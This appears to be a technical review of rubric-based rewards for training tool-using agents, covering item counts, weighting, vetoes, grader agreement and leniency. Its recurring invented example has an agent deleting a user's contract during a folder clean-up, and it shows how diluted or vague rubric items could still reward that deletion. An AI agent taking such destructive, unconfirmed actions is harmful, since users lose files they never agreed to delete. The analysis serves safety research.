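The agent's pass rate on the fixed rubric reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and averaged about 95% over all of training. When all six runs in a group passed every item, their rewards were equal and the agent learned nothing from them. If only one verdict differed within a group, it determined all six advantages, even if it was a grading error.

The generated rubrics stayed difficult, with agents passing an average of 66.9% of the items without step credit and 74.2% with it. Gandhi and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to write items that at least one run would probably fail, so these lower figures don't mean that the agents were worse.

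To compare the agents on the same scale, Gandhi and colleagues also scored full DRACO's training runs against the 21 fixed items. The agent passed 91.3%, even though it had never trained on them. The researchers conclude that the generated rubrics cover what the fixed ones do. However, the agent's 8.7% failure rate is well above the roughly 5% rate for agents trained on the fixed rubric. The overall pass rate also doesn't show whether the extra failures involved harmful actions.

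Saturation also explains why step credit, which needs a mix of passes and fails, helped the fixed rubric so little. The share of runs without a usable mix rose from 23.6% in the first ten steps to 91.9% in the last quarter of training with the fixed rubric, and from 29.7% to 56.5% with generated rubrics. The 81.9% score for the fixed rubric with step credit is therefore a poor test of step credit, which was inactive for most of training.

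### Removing the items that no run failed

All four rubric versions remove an item from a group's reward if none of the six runs failed it. A fixed item returns when the agent attempts the next task. Gandhi and colleagues did not test how this removal affects a safety item that agents rarely fail, so the rest of this subsection is inferred from their formulas and prompts.

GRPO still penalizes a rare failure after the items that every run passed are removed. If K items apply to every run and a run fails f of them, DRACO's reward is 1 − 2f/K. The removal lowers K, which increases every difference in reward between runs by the same factor. That factor cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For example, if one of six runs deletes the contract and fails the safety item while the other five pass everything, the failing run's advantage is −2.24 whether the rubric contains twenty items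 or only that one.

But the safety item has no influence while every run passes it, with or without the removal. If other items reward speed, the agent might gradually become careless, and the safety item would counter this only after a run failed it. In DRACO's 9,600 training runs, an item that the agent failed once in every 1,000 runs would affect about ten groups.

Removing an item that every run passes does affect step credit. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation before deleting in all six runs, and the grader cites that question as the cause of a failed item about unnecessary steps. If the confirmation item stayed in the rubric, the step would have one pass and one fail, and its weight in a below-average run would be 0.5. Without that item, the step has only the fail, and its weight is 1. Training would then more strongly discourage the agent from asking.

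Generated rubrics also risk having no safety item at all. The prompts tell GPT-5.4 to leave out basic requirements that nearly every run meets, such as staying within the allowed tools, unless breaking them is a realistic failure. GPT-5.4 also discards any item that all six runs would pass. If a run does something harmful, GPT-5.4 has to detect the harm while reading the run and write an item about it. It could easily miss the deleted contract if the run otherwise looks like a successful clean-up. A fixed item about deletions would at least make the grader check for them.

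Untrained agents failed the fixed rubric's "Uses allowed tools only" item in 2.8% of runs. If failures were independent, about 16% of groups of six runs would include at least one failure (1 − 0.972⁶), and the item would be removed from the other 84%.

A developer could avoid much of this risk by grading every run on a short, fixed list of safety items as well as on items generated for the task. The safety items would still count towards step credit when every run passed them, and the developer could track their pass rates to see whether the agent was becoming less careful.

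### The item on protecting secrets

Untrained agents failed one safety-related item, "Protects secret values", in 81.8% of runs. This item requires the agent to avoid printing passwords or access tokens, although it may use them to log in. The agent's instructions may have contributed to the failures, because they include a worked example that prints a list of passwords.

Most fixed items were close to their maximum pass rate within 20 training steps, but the password item started below 20% and took longer to improve. Step credit had its clearest advantage on this item, probably because a password usually appears as a result of one identifiable step, which the grader can easily cite.

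GPT-5.4 also produced the rule against exposing secrets without being given it. Only 18 of DRACO's generated items appeared in ten or more tasks, and seven of those were different wordings of this rule. Generated rubrics can therefore pick up a common safety failure. The result is weaker evidence that they can pick up rare ones, and it relies on the grader's verdicts during training rather than a separate safety test.

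### Rubrics that change during training

Other projects also revise criteria as the model improves. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to do in-depth research, maintains a pool of criteria that it updates from the agent's latest outputs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives new criteria by comparing pairs of answers. Moonshot AI instead trained its Kimi K2 model with standing rubrics, which do not depend on the task.

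Revising the criteria does not always produce a better agent. Tian and colleagues' baselines for question answering included DR Tulu's method and the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which keeps each question's rubric fixed. The fixed rubrics did better in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The comparison may be unfair to DR Tulu, because a short factual answer has fewer qualities to evaluate than a research report.

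The reward from a fixed rubric can also change during training if the rubric's items are introduced one at a time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer health questions, using a rubric of 13 general items. It introduced a new item every 50 steps and gave it half of the weight, while the earlier items shared the other half. The table shows how much each method improved the model's score on HealthBench and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had checked.

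| Reward | HealthBench | Checked subset |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| A rubric for each question | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| 13 fixed items, added one by one | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| The same, with answers compared in pairs | +14.60% | +25.38% |

The third row is the most useful comparison for agents because it leaves out the pairwise grading. Gradually adding fixed items matched question-specific rubrics on the full benchmark and did much better on the checked subset. Some of DRACO's gain from generated items might therefore come from a reward that keeps changing rather than from a closer fit to each task. But Motwani and colleagues built their 13 items from HealthBench's own scoring criteria, which gave the fixed rubric an advantage. Their model also wrote answers without calling tools.

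If rubric items are introduced gradually, it would be safer to include the safety items from the start and add only the quality items over time. If an item about confirming deletions came last, for example, the agent would spend most of its training without it.

### Three fixed items in place of ARCO's generated ones

Tian and colleagues tested ARCO with three fixed criteria per dataset, reused at every step. The agent still received a score for each step, so this tests the criteria more directly than a comparison with methods that score whole runs. The table shows exact-match scores where possible and otherwise F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

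| Dataset and agent | Measure | Generated items | Fixed items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | exact match | 42.8 | 38.0 | 4.8 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | exact match | 36.4 | 35.0 | 1.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | exact match | 65.2 | 63.8 | 1.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama | F1 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 1.0 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | F1 | 35.6 | 35.6 | −0.1 |
| MuSiQue, Llama | F1 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 0.6 |

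Each score comes from 500 questions, so chance alone could produce differences of a few points. If the agent answers a share p of the questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / 500)

or about 2.2 points when p is near 0.4. For the difference between two independent scores of 42.8% and 38.0%, it is about 3.1 points. An approximate 95% interval around the largest difference therefore runs from −1.3 to 10.9 points, which includes zero.

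This estimate probably overstates the uncertainty, because both agents answered the same questions. If they differed in correctness on only 20% of the questions, the standard error would fall to about 2.0 points, and a 4.8-point gap would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions. The smaller gaps would still be unconvincing on their own. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs.

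The fixed criteria may also have been a weak alternative. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent did better with no written criteria (39.8%) than with the three fixed ones. Three criteria that have to suit both searches and final answers can't be very specific to either. A fairer test might use one fixed list for searches and another for answers, which would provide much of the specificity of generated criteria without generating any during training.

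Another variant kept the generated criteria but hid the run's history from the rubric model. This lowered exact matches in all six combinations, though only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. History would probably matter more for the delete call, since without it the rubric model would have no record of whether the agent had inspected the folder.

### Fixed and generated weights in safety training

RUBAS compared two ways of setting the weights of its four dimensions, using task-specific items in both. In one version, GPT-5.1 chose weights for each task when it wrote the items. In the other, the weights were fixed for each task type. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with fixed weights, and utility changed by −1.0 to +0.8 points.

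Generated weights offered no clear benefit. The evidence that fixed weights are safer is also weak, because the researchers appear to have trained each version once and chose fixed weights for the main experiments based on this same comparison. The largest difference was on GLM-4.7-Flash, whose training had collapsed under the simpler rewards.

Developers still have a good reason to fix the weights. The weights set how much usefulness a developer will give up to prevent harm, and this shouldn't vary with a language model's reading of each request. In the delete-call example, changing one weight was enough to reward the agent that destroyed the contract. If the weights are fixed, a person can look for such reversals before training.

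Generated items also need checking. RUBAS had people revise the rubrics for 200 training tasks and compared how the original and revised versions scored the same runs. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because reviewers fixed items that were too permissive or vague. Of three models, GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics whose scores were closest to those from the revised versions, with a weighted average difference of 0.115. When GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for the same tasks five times, the scores varied by 0.120 on a similar measure. Rerunning the generator therefore changed the scores about as much as human revision did, but only human revision made them consistently stricter.

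## Training experiments on the number of items

Tian and colleagues trained ARCO with one, three, five, seven or nine rubric items per step. Three items gave the most correct answers, but the differences could easily be due to chance, and the longer lists consisted mostly of paraphrases. Experiments without tool calls suggest that longer lists can help when the extra items check something new. All of this evidence concerns task success or answer quality, not safety.

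### ARCO with one to nine items per step

Tian and colleagues varied the number of items per list using one dataset, HotpotQA, and one agent, Qwen3-4B. For each length, they had a model annotate the same warm-up runs again, then trained both the rubric model and the agent again.

| Items per step | Exact match | Correct out of 500 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 205 | 53.52 |
| 3 | 42.8 | 214 | 55.07 |
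| 5 | 41.4 | 207 | 54.30 |
| 7 | 40.6 | 203 | 53.63 |
| 9 | 42.4 | 212 | 55.15 |

The best and worst settings differ by 11 questions, or 2.2 points, which is about the standard error of a single score. Even if the number of items had no effect and any two of the five agents differed in correctness on only 10% of the questions, the gap between the best and worst agent would average about 2.3 points. Random differences between training runs would widen it.

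The results don't clearly favor three items either. Exact match falls after three items but recovers at nine, where F1 is highest. The main experiments used three items, so the rest of the training recipe may suit that number best.

With one item, ARCO tied with the better outcome-only method on this dataset, and with seven it scored slightly lower. Using too few or too many items may therefore erase ARCO's advantage. These differences could also be noise, in which case its 1.8-point lead on this dataset could be noise too.

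### What the extra items covered

To find out what the longer lists contained, Tian and colleagues converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then grouped each step's items with K-Means, a clustering algorithm, and counted each group as one theme.

Nine items covered about three themes on average. The ratio of themes to items roughly halved between three items and nine, which implies that three items covered about two themes and the six extra items added about one more. Tian and colleagues don't explain how they chose the number of groups for K-Means, so these counts are approximate.

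Few of the surplus items were exact copies. In one published example, seven differently worded items all assessed the same theme. The rubric model gave such paraphrases slightly different scores. Tian and colleagues interpret the repetition as a way of emphasizing important themes. Because the step's score is a plain average, a theme with five of the nine items controls five ninths of it. But nobody chose that weight, and there is no sign in the results that it helped.

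ARCO is also an unusual test of list length because its rubric model scores the whole list at once instead of scoring each item separately. Nine distinct items might help more if the grader judged them one at a time.

### Why more verdicts remove less noise than expected

Even items that cover the same ground could be useful if averaging their verdicts cancelled out the grader's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Let σ² be the variance of the error in one verdict and r the correlation between the errors on any two items. The sum of n errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

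variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The table shows the result as a multiple of the variance for a single item.

| Items | r = 0 | r = 0.26 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

If the errors on different items have a correlation of 0.5, going from three items to nine lowers the variance only from 0.67 to 0.56, and adding more items can't bring it below 0.5. Errors become correlated when several verdicts depend on the same reading of a run. If the grader mistakes the scanned contract for an installer, it will wrongly pass both "deletes only installers" and "leaves personal documents alone".

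The middle column uses a measured value from essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines halo, the tendency for a grader's impression of one trait to affect its scores for others. Across twelve model graders, the remaining correlation between traits averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters generally showed at least as much halo on the same traits. Essay scores are only a rough guide to yes/no verdicts on tool calls, but these results suggest that a correlation of zero is too optimistic.

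Items that paraphrase existing ones are probably the least useful to add. Yazdani and colleagues checked whether pairs of items still gave overlapping information after accounting for an answer's overall quality. The share of pairs that did was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above chance among the most similarly worded pairs, and within 0.7 points of chance among the least similar.

In the same study, 52% to 80% of items also received the same verdict for every answer in a group, so they could not help GRPO compare those answers. On a ten-item list, that leaves two to five items to determine which answers training reinforces.

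### Evidence for longer lists

The strongest evidence against very short lists comes from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which presents a method for judging multimodal output, such as images. The grader's agreement with human preferences rose from 69.8% with one item to 74.4% with twenty. The gain was only 0.4 points at five items, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of it. The paper still recommends five items as a practical default. These figures measure how well a grader chooses between two outputs, not how well a model performs after training on the grader's choices.

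Yazdani and colleagues trained models on written answers rather than tool calls. Models trained with ordinary GRPO scored 2.3 points lower on average when the grader judged a random half of the items than when the grader judged all of them. The score was the share of all items that the answers met, so it includes the effect of anything the model failed to learn from the missing half. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a broad range of items worked better than essential items alone.

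In contrast, *CDRRM* (2026) concludes that many items are redundant. Most examples in the rubric datasets it examined had at least seven items. The researchers randomly removed one to three items and retrained a reward model, which learns to choose the better of two answers. Both results can be true, because a few items may be enough to identify the better answer while a model still needs the full list to learn everything a good answer should contain.

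### Double counting and dilution

Overlapping items are also a problem because the reward counts one mistake several times. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests treating an item as redundant if removing it would change only how points are distributed, not what the rubric evaluates. Related items aren't necessarily redundant. For example, listing the Downloads folder makes it easier to delete the right files, but an agent can do either without the other.

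A long list also dilutes the penalty for failing its most important item. With equally weighted items, deleting the contract lowers the reward by 0.25 on a four-item list but only 0.05 on a twenty-item list. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which restores the full penalty if the runs differ only in whether they deleted the contract. The penalty is still diluted when the runs also differ on other items, and a long list has more items on which they can differ. CM2 sets the standard deviation to 1, so the penalty shrinks even when nothing else differs.

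In an invented example, a checklist for clearing the Downloads folder has twenty items. One item requires the contract to remain, and three overlapping items require the final reply to list the deleted files, summarize what was removed and tell the user what has gone. A destructive agent deletes the contract but does everything else well. A terse agent clears the folder safely but replies only "Done", so it fails all three reply items. An idle agent does nothing and meets only the contract item.

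| Rubric | Destructive | Terse | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 equal items | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Reply items merged into one, leaving 18 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| The same, with a weight of 6 for the contract | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| The same 18 equal items, with a veto for the contract | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

On the original list, the destructive agent scores highest. Merging the paraphrases only produces a tie. Giving the contract item a weight of 6 restores its share to about a quarter of the total, as on the four-item list, and puts the terse agent ahead. But the destructive agent still scores far above the idle one, so training could reinforce the deletion in a group where most runs achieve little. Preventing this would take a weight above 17 on the contract item, whereas a veto prevents it however long the list is.

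The veto has this effect only if it applies to the whole reward, which the strict items in *RUBAS* do not. A veto also makes grading errors more serious. If a list has five veto items and the grader wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently, about 10% of harmless runs will receive a reward of zero (1 − 0.98⁵).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a reweighting experiment that shows how common these problems are. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items (13.5% of all items), set the weight of duplicates (11.3%) and formatting items (7.2%) to zero, and gave a weight of −1 to items that rewarded needless tests (2.6%). If all items had started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical items' share of the positive weight from 13.5% to about 38%. The paper's main method instead groups many small items into a few broader dimensions.

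Broader items make failures harder to diagnose. If one item requires the agent both to list the folder and to spare the contract, a fail doesn't show which part went wrong. That matters for methods such as DRACO, which have to trace each verdict to a step. The guidelines for rubric writers in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) warn against punishing an error more than once, but they also ask writers to split up items that combine several requirements.

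### How many items published methods use

The same guidelines state that there is no gold standard for the number of items. Researchers seem to have chosen the number for most published methods without comparing it with others. For instance, Gunjal and colleagues asked for 7 to 20 items per answer. *APTER* (2026), which trains models on mathematical and medical questions, averaged 4.82 items per question before refining them and 4.09 after. It also replaced these with five general items for every question, but this changed the items' content as well as their number.

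*Autorubric* (2026) ran its training experiment on a dataset with 4 to 9 rubric items per prompt. The researchers chose this dataset partly because its rubrics varied little in length, so length differences would be less likely to distort the results.

| Source | What the items grade | Number of items | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | one step | 3 | trained agents with 1 to 9 |
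| Bansal and colleagues | one search query | 4 | drawn from experts' explanations |
| Gandhi and colleagues, fixed rubric | one run | 21 | merged from a model's proposals |
| Gunjal and colleagues | one answer | 7–20 requested | chosen |
| *APTER* | one answer | 4.09 on average | result of refinement |
| *Autorubric* | one answer | 7.44 on average | came with the dataset |
| *Auto-Rubric as Reward* | a pair of outputs | 5 | tested the grader with 1 to 20 |

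In CM2, where the weights for each turn add up to 1, every extra item takes weight from the others.

The model that writes the rubrics can also be trained to keep them short. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives this model a reward of 1 if its rubric ranks two answers as a human did, and −1 if it doesn't. The shortest successful rubric gets 1.1 instead, but only if the successful ones average at least five items, so that the model isn't rewarded for shortening rubrics that are already short.

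### One grading call or one for each item

The practical objection to a long list is the cost of grading it. Some methods judge each item separately, while others, including *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the grader the whole rubric and ask for a list of yes/no verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two approaches on 1,021 texts and 5,003 item judgments, using three inexpensive language models as graders.

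Judging items separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the expense came from the reasoning and explanations that graders produce for every item in both cases. For one grader, judging separately cost about 2.5 times as much on dialogues with ten items each. The main conclusions about the graders' accuracy were the same either way.

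A failed request loses fewer verdicts when each verdict has its own call. With one call per text, five failed requests to one grader lost 24 verdicts, whereas nine failures with separate calls lost nine. Separate calls may also reduce halo, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch made them the primary mode, but the cost comparison doesn't measure that effect.

The cost gap could be larger for agents. Most of the texts in the study were short, while a CM2 dialogue can reach 10,000 tokens. For a dialogue of that length, a grader that checks nine items separately would read 90,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Providers charge less when a request begins with text they have recently processed, but Rao and Callison-Burch put each item before the text, so providers could rarely reuse the text. Putting the dialogue first and the item last should let a provider reuse the dialogue.

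Yazdani and colleagues reduce the work of grading by judging only the items that their statistical model predicts will be most informative. With half the items, this method scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full list, but about 1.2 points below its own full-list score. It also cut the time for each training step by about a quarter.

This saving could be dangerous for a safety item. Under the method's formula, an item with a predicted pass rate of 99% is about one ninth as informative as an equally discriminating item with a predicted pass rate of 50%. The method would therefore tend to skip the contract item while failures were rare, so the grader could miss the one run that deleted the contract. DRACO also drops items that every run passed, but only after the grader has checked them.

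### Choosing items for one tool call

For a single tool call, three or four items that each check something different are a reasonable starting point, as with the original four items for the delete call. A fifth item on whether a backup exists would add information, but one on whether the agent was "careful" would mostly repeat the others. ARCO's results are not a reason to leave out the backup item to keep the list short, because the longer lists in ARCO rarely contained items this distinct.

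No experiment described here varied the number of items and counted harmful calls. A direct test would train the same agent on lists of 4, 9 and 20 items, each including the same item about protecting files. One version would weight all items equally, and the other would always give the protective item a quarter of the total weight. If longer lists led to more harmful deletions only in the first version, the likely cause would be dilution of the protective item's weight. An increase in both would suggest that the extra items made the grader less accurate or drew the agent towards other goals.

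## Measurements of graders: score anchors, agreement and leniency

The reward from a rubric depends on how the grader judges each item. Two graders can agree on most verdicts even though one of them misses many failures. In 2026 measurements, Gandhi and colleagues had an agent's own model grade the agent's runs. The model gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 in 89.4% of cases but passed 30.4% of the items that GPT-5.4 failed. Score anchors, which are written descriptions or examples that define what a verdict means, can make a grader's standard more uniform, but the standard can still be wrong.

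The figures from DRACO mostly concern task completion, and those from RUBAS concern safety rubrics. Neither set counts harmful calls.

### Random differences within a group

GRPO compares runs of the same task, so a grader that adds 0.2 to every run's score also raises the group's mean by 0.2 and leaves the advantages unchanged. A grader that is more lenient with some runs than others distorts the advantages. This can easily happen when it grades each run in a separate call and can't see what it accepted in the others.

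Suppose one run deserves 0.55 and another 0.50, and the grader's random error on each score has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, so the worse run scores higher about 24% of the time. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores turns any gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so in those cases training would reinforce the worse run as strongly as if it had scored far higher.

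Zhang and colleagues prefer yes/no items partly for this reason, although they did not measure the benefit. A score anchor addresses the same problem by giving the grader the same standard in every call.

### Four kinds of verdict

If an agent asks whether it may delete four named installers and the user replies "I suppose so", the grading scale determines how much the grader has to decide for itself.

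| Scale | What the grader decides about the confirmation | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no with a pass condition | whether the reply meets the condition | CM2 |
| Pass, fail or not applicable | the same, and whether the item applies to this run | DRACO |
| Described levels | which description fits best, such as "no question", "vague question" or "clear agreement" | SCRIBE, from 0 to 3 |
| 1 to 10 without descriptions | what counts as a 6 | the baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards* |

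The "not applicable" verdict matters when an agent never reaches the situation that an item covers. Suppose a run passes three items and fails one, and a fifth item, on confirming deletions, does not apply because the agent deleted nothing. DRACO's reward is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If the grader had to choose pass or fail for the fifth item, the choice would be arbitrary, and the reward would be 0.6 for a pass or 0.2 for a fail. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 used "not applicable" for 10.7% of judgments on the fixed rubric and 1.9% on the generated rubrics.

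The "not applicable" verdict needs an anchor too. If the grader uses it on the confirmation item whenever a deletion looks harmless, the item no longer protects anything. A grader may also be unable to tell what happened, for instance if a tool response is missing. *Autorubric* lists explicit abstention among the techniques that make grading more reliable. Its software also lets one rubric combine yes/no items, ordered levels and unordered categories.

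A scale that describes each score level gives credit for partial progress. For example, a yes/no item could fail both an agent that asks a vague question and one that never asks, even though the first did better. But each extra level adds a boundary that the grader can apply inconsistently.

Not all the evidence favours coarse verdicts. The best variant in *Rubrics as Rewards* used a single rating from 1 to 10, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averaged repeated scores on a scale from 0 to 100. A fine scale may work if the grader has written criteria or if averaging removes much of the noise.

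### Grouping scores that mean the same thing

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coarser scores improve training. They studied reward models that score a whole written answer, not graders that check rubric items, and found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers.

In one example, the reward model Skywork scored answers to a prompt for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won no title that year, got −18.8. The model ranked a wrong answer above a correct one and separated two correct answers by 18 points.

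Viswanathan and colleagues measure two of a grader's abilities separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that the grader gives a better answer a higher score, and specificity is the probability that it gives two equally good answers the same score. In practice, both measures ignore gaps smaller than a chosen tolerance, ε.

Their mathematical argument assumes that answers fall into quality classes. Suppose the average scores of neighbouring classes are 1 apart, and each score contains an error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. A better answer then always outscores a worse one, but equally good answers almost never tie. Raising the tolerance produces more ties and also hides some real differences. For neighbouring classes,

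discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε × (2 − ε)

The average of the two is highest at ε = 2/3, where they are 7/9 and 8/9, averaging 5/6. With only two classes, a cut-off halfway between them gives 1 on both.

The position of the cut-off is crucial. If it lies a distance d from a class's average score, the share of equally good pairs that it separates is

1/2 − 2d²

or zero once d reaches 0.5. A cut-off through the middle of a class separates half of all equally good pairs, and the two answers in each of those pairs then receive opposite verdicts.

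The same reasoning suggests that a yes/no format alone won't make a grader consistent. If an item is just "Did the user confirm?", the grader has to choose the cut-off between yes and no. If many users reply with something like "I suppose so", that cut-off may fall in the middle of the most common cases. A good pass condition specifies in advance how to grade the common borderline cases.

Viswanathan and colleagues had no predefined cut-offs, so they estimated them from the reward model's uncertainty. They scored answers repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then used the variation in scores to decide which answers belonged in the same group. This improved specificity but modestly reduced discriminative ability.

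They also trained policies on the grouped scores. In one experiment, they mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. With raw scores, the policy pursued style at the expense of the instructions, and grouping the scores largely prevented this. On three tests of instruction-following and mathematics, grouped scores were never significantly worse than raw scores and were often much better. These results support coarser rewards in general, but the tests involved no tool calls and did not compare yes/no items with described levels.

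### An anchored item for a tool call

CM2's checklist items show how much an anchor can specify. The table breaks down a published example from Zhang and colleagues, in which a user's chosen van costs more than the target payment of $500. The last column contains an invented item for the delete call.

| Part of the item | Published example | Item for the delete call |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | the passage in the recorded reply about exceeding the target | the recorded question that lists four installers, and the delete call that follows the user's answer |
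| Step type | final reply | tool call |
| Question | Does the agent suggest cheaper options instead of writing a caption? | Did the user agree to the deletion of every file in this call? |
| Pass condition | The reply offers at least one way to lower the cost and contains no caption. | Before the call, the agent named every file and the user accepted. "I suppose so" counts as acceptance, but a question or a change of subject does not. |
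| Failure examples | The agent writes the caption anyway, or offers no alternative. | The agent asks only "Shall I go ahead?", or deletes a file that it did not name. |

The table lists the fields that help define what a verdict means and omits those that control its effect, such as the item's weight and prerequisites.

The evidence comes from the recorded run that GPT-5 used to write the checklist, not from the run the grader is judging. It ties the item to something an agent did. A new run may meet the requirement in a different way, so the pass condition has to describe the requirement rather than the recorded solution.

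Even the published item accepts any option that lowers the cost, so an agent could pass by suggesting a cut in the payment from $700 to $650, which is still $150 over the target. A stricter condition would require at least one option within the target.

The invented item fixes a problem in the first delete-call example, where the sweeping agent asked "Shall I go ahead?" and then deleted everything, including the contract. When the confirmation item had a weight of 3, that agent scored 0.67 and the selective agent scored 0.50. The vague question does not meet the new pass condition, so the sweeping agent's reward falls to 1/6, or 0.17, while the selective agent's stays at 0.50. The weights are unchanged, so the clearer definition alone restores the right order.

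*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test an item before training. At Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, an expert drafts the item, grades a reference answer by hand and checks whether the grader agrees. If it doesn't, the expert looks for an ambiguity in the wording. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too.

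One item required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert narrowed the definition to the repetition of initial stressed consonants, and the grader then judged both the original and the edited poem correctly. A developer could test the item for the delete call in a similar way, by taking a run that passes, replacing the user's "yes" with "what is the second file?", and checking that the item now fails.

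Rubrics produced this way raised a small model's average pass rate by 15.5 percentage points on held-out written tasks. That figure measures the effect of the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the checking contributed. Mehta and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yamauchi and colleagues, which found that clear criteria matter more for a grader's reliability than asking it to reason step by step.

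### How human revision changed RUBAS's scores

RUBAS compares model-written rubrics with a human-revised reference. The comparison tests how well models write rubrics, but it reveals little about how consistently a language model grades a run, because code checks almost every item. GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B each wrote rubrics for the same 200 tasks, and every rubric was used to score the same eight runs of its task on a scale from −1 to 1.

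The table shows the average distance between each model's scores and the reference scores. The last row shows how far apart GPT-5.1's scores were when it wrote the rubrics five times.

| Rubric writer | Benign | Sensitive | Harmful | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.110 | 0.247 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
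| GPT-5.1, repeated | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.120 |

GPT-5.1 comes closest to the reference overall, but the comparison favours it because the reference started as its own output. Its lead over Gemini-3-Pro is 0.013, about a tenth of the distance between two of its own attempts. The study therefore offers little reason to prefer one of these models over another.

All three models came closest to the stricter, human-revised reference on harmful tasks, where the right behaviour is usually to refuse or stop. They were furthest from it on sensitive tasks, such as clearing a folder, where the user's goal is legitimate but a mistake can have serious consequences. Careful anchors probably matter most for sensitive tasks.

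*RUBAS* averages the scores of the eight runs before comparing rubrics, which may also hide differences that matter for training. Suppose one rubric gives two runs 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, so the distance between the rubrics is zero, yet GRPO would reinforce opposite runs. Comparing how the rubrics rank the eight runs would better show their effect on the agent.

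### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of verdicts should be passes, a grader that passes everything is right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The grader that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

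In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured kappa for 21 language models that chose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, which uses expert preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it agreed with the experts on 84.9% of comparisons. Across all 21 models, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. If a grader and the experts each prefer the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and 84.9% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that the experts called ties. The low kappa suggests that it includes them, in which case the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. Correcting for chance is still useful for rubric items, where passes often outnumber fails.

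### An agent's model as its own grader

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent's own model could replace GPT-5.4, the most expensive part of DRACO, as the grader. They replayed the grading requests from one training run. At each training step, they sent the prompts GPT-5.4 had received to the agent's model as it stood one step earlier. Both graders therefore scored the same work, which would not have been the case if two agents had been trained with different graders, because the agents would soon have behaved differently.

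The replay covered 9,590 runs and 60,689 verdicts. GPT-5.4 and the agent's model agreed on 89.4% of the verdicts. GPT-5.4 passed 72.0% of the items, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with it 72.0% of the time. The agent's model passed about 79%. From the published counts, chance agreement is therefore about 0.62, and kappa is roughly (0.894 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.72.

The disagreements were very uneven:

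| GPT-5.4's verdict | Number of items | Opposite verdict from the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 15,840 | 4,817 passed (30.4%) |
| Pass | 43,706 | 560 failed (1.3%) |

The agent's model also became more lenient. It passed 22.1% of the items that GPT-5.4 failed in the first quarter of training and 34.9% in the last. Overall agreement barely reflected this change, falling only from 90.8% to 89.0%, partly because GPT-5.4 failed fewer items. It failed 31.5% in the first quarter and 23.8% in the last, so lenient errors rose only from about 7% to 8% of all verdicts.

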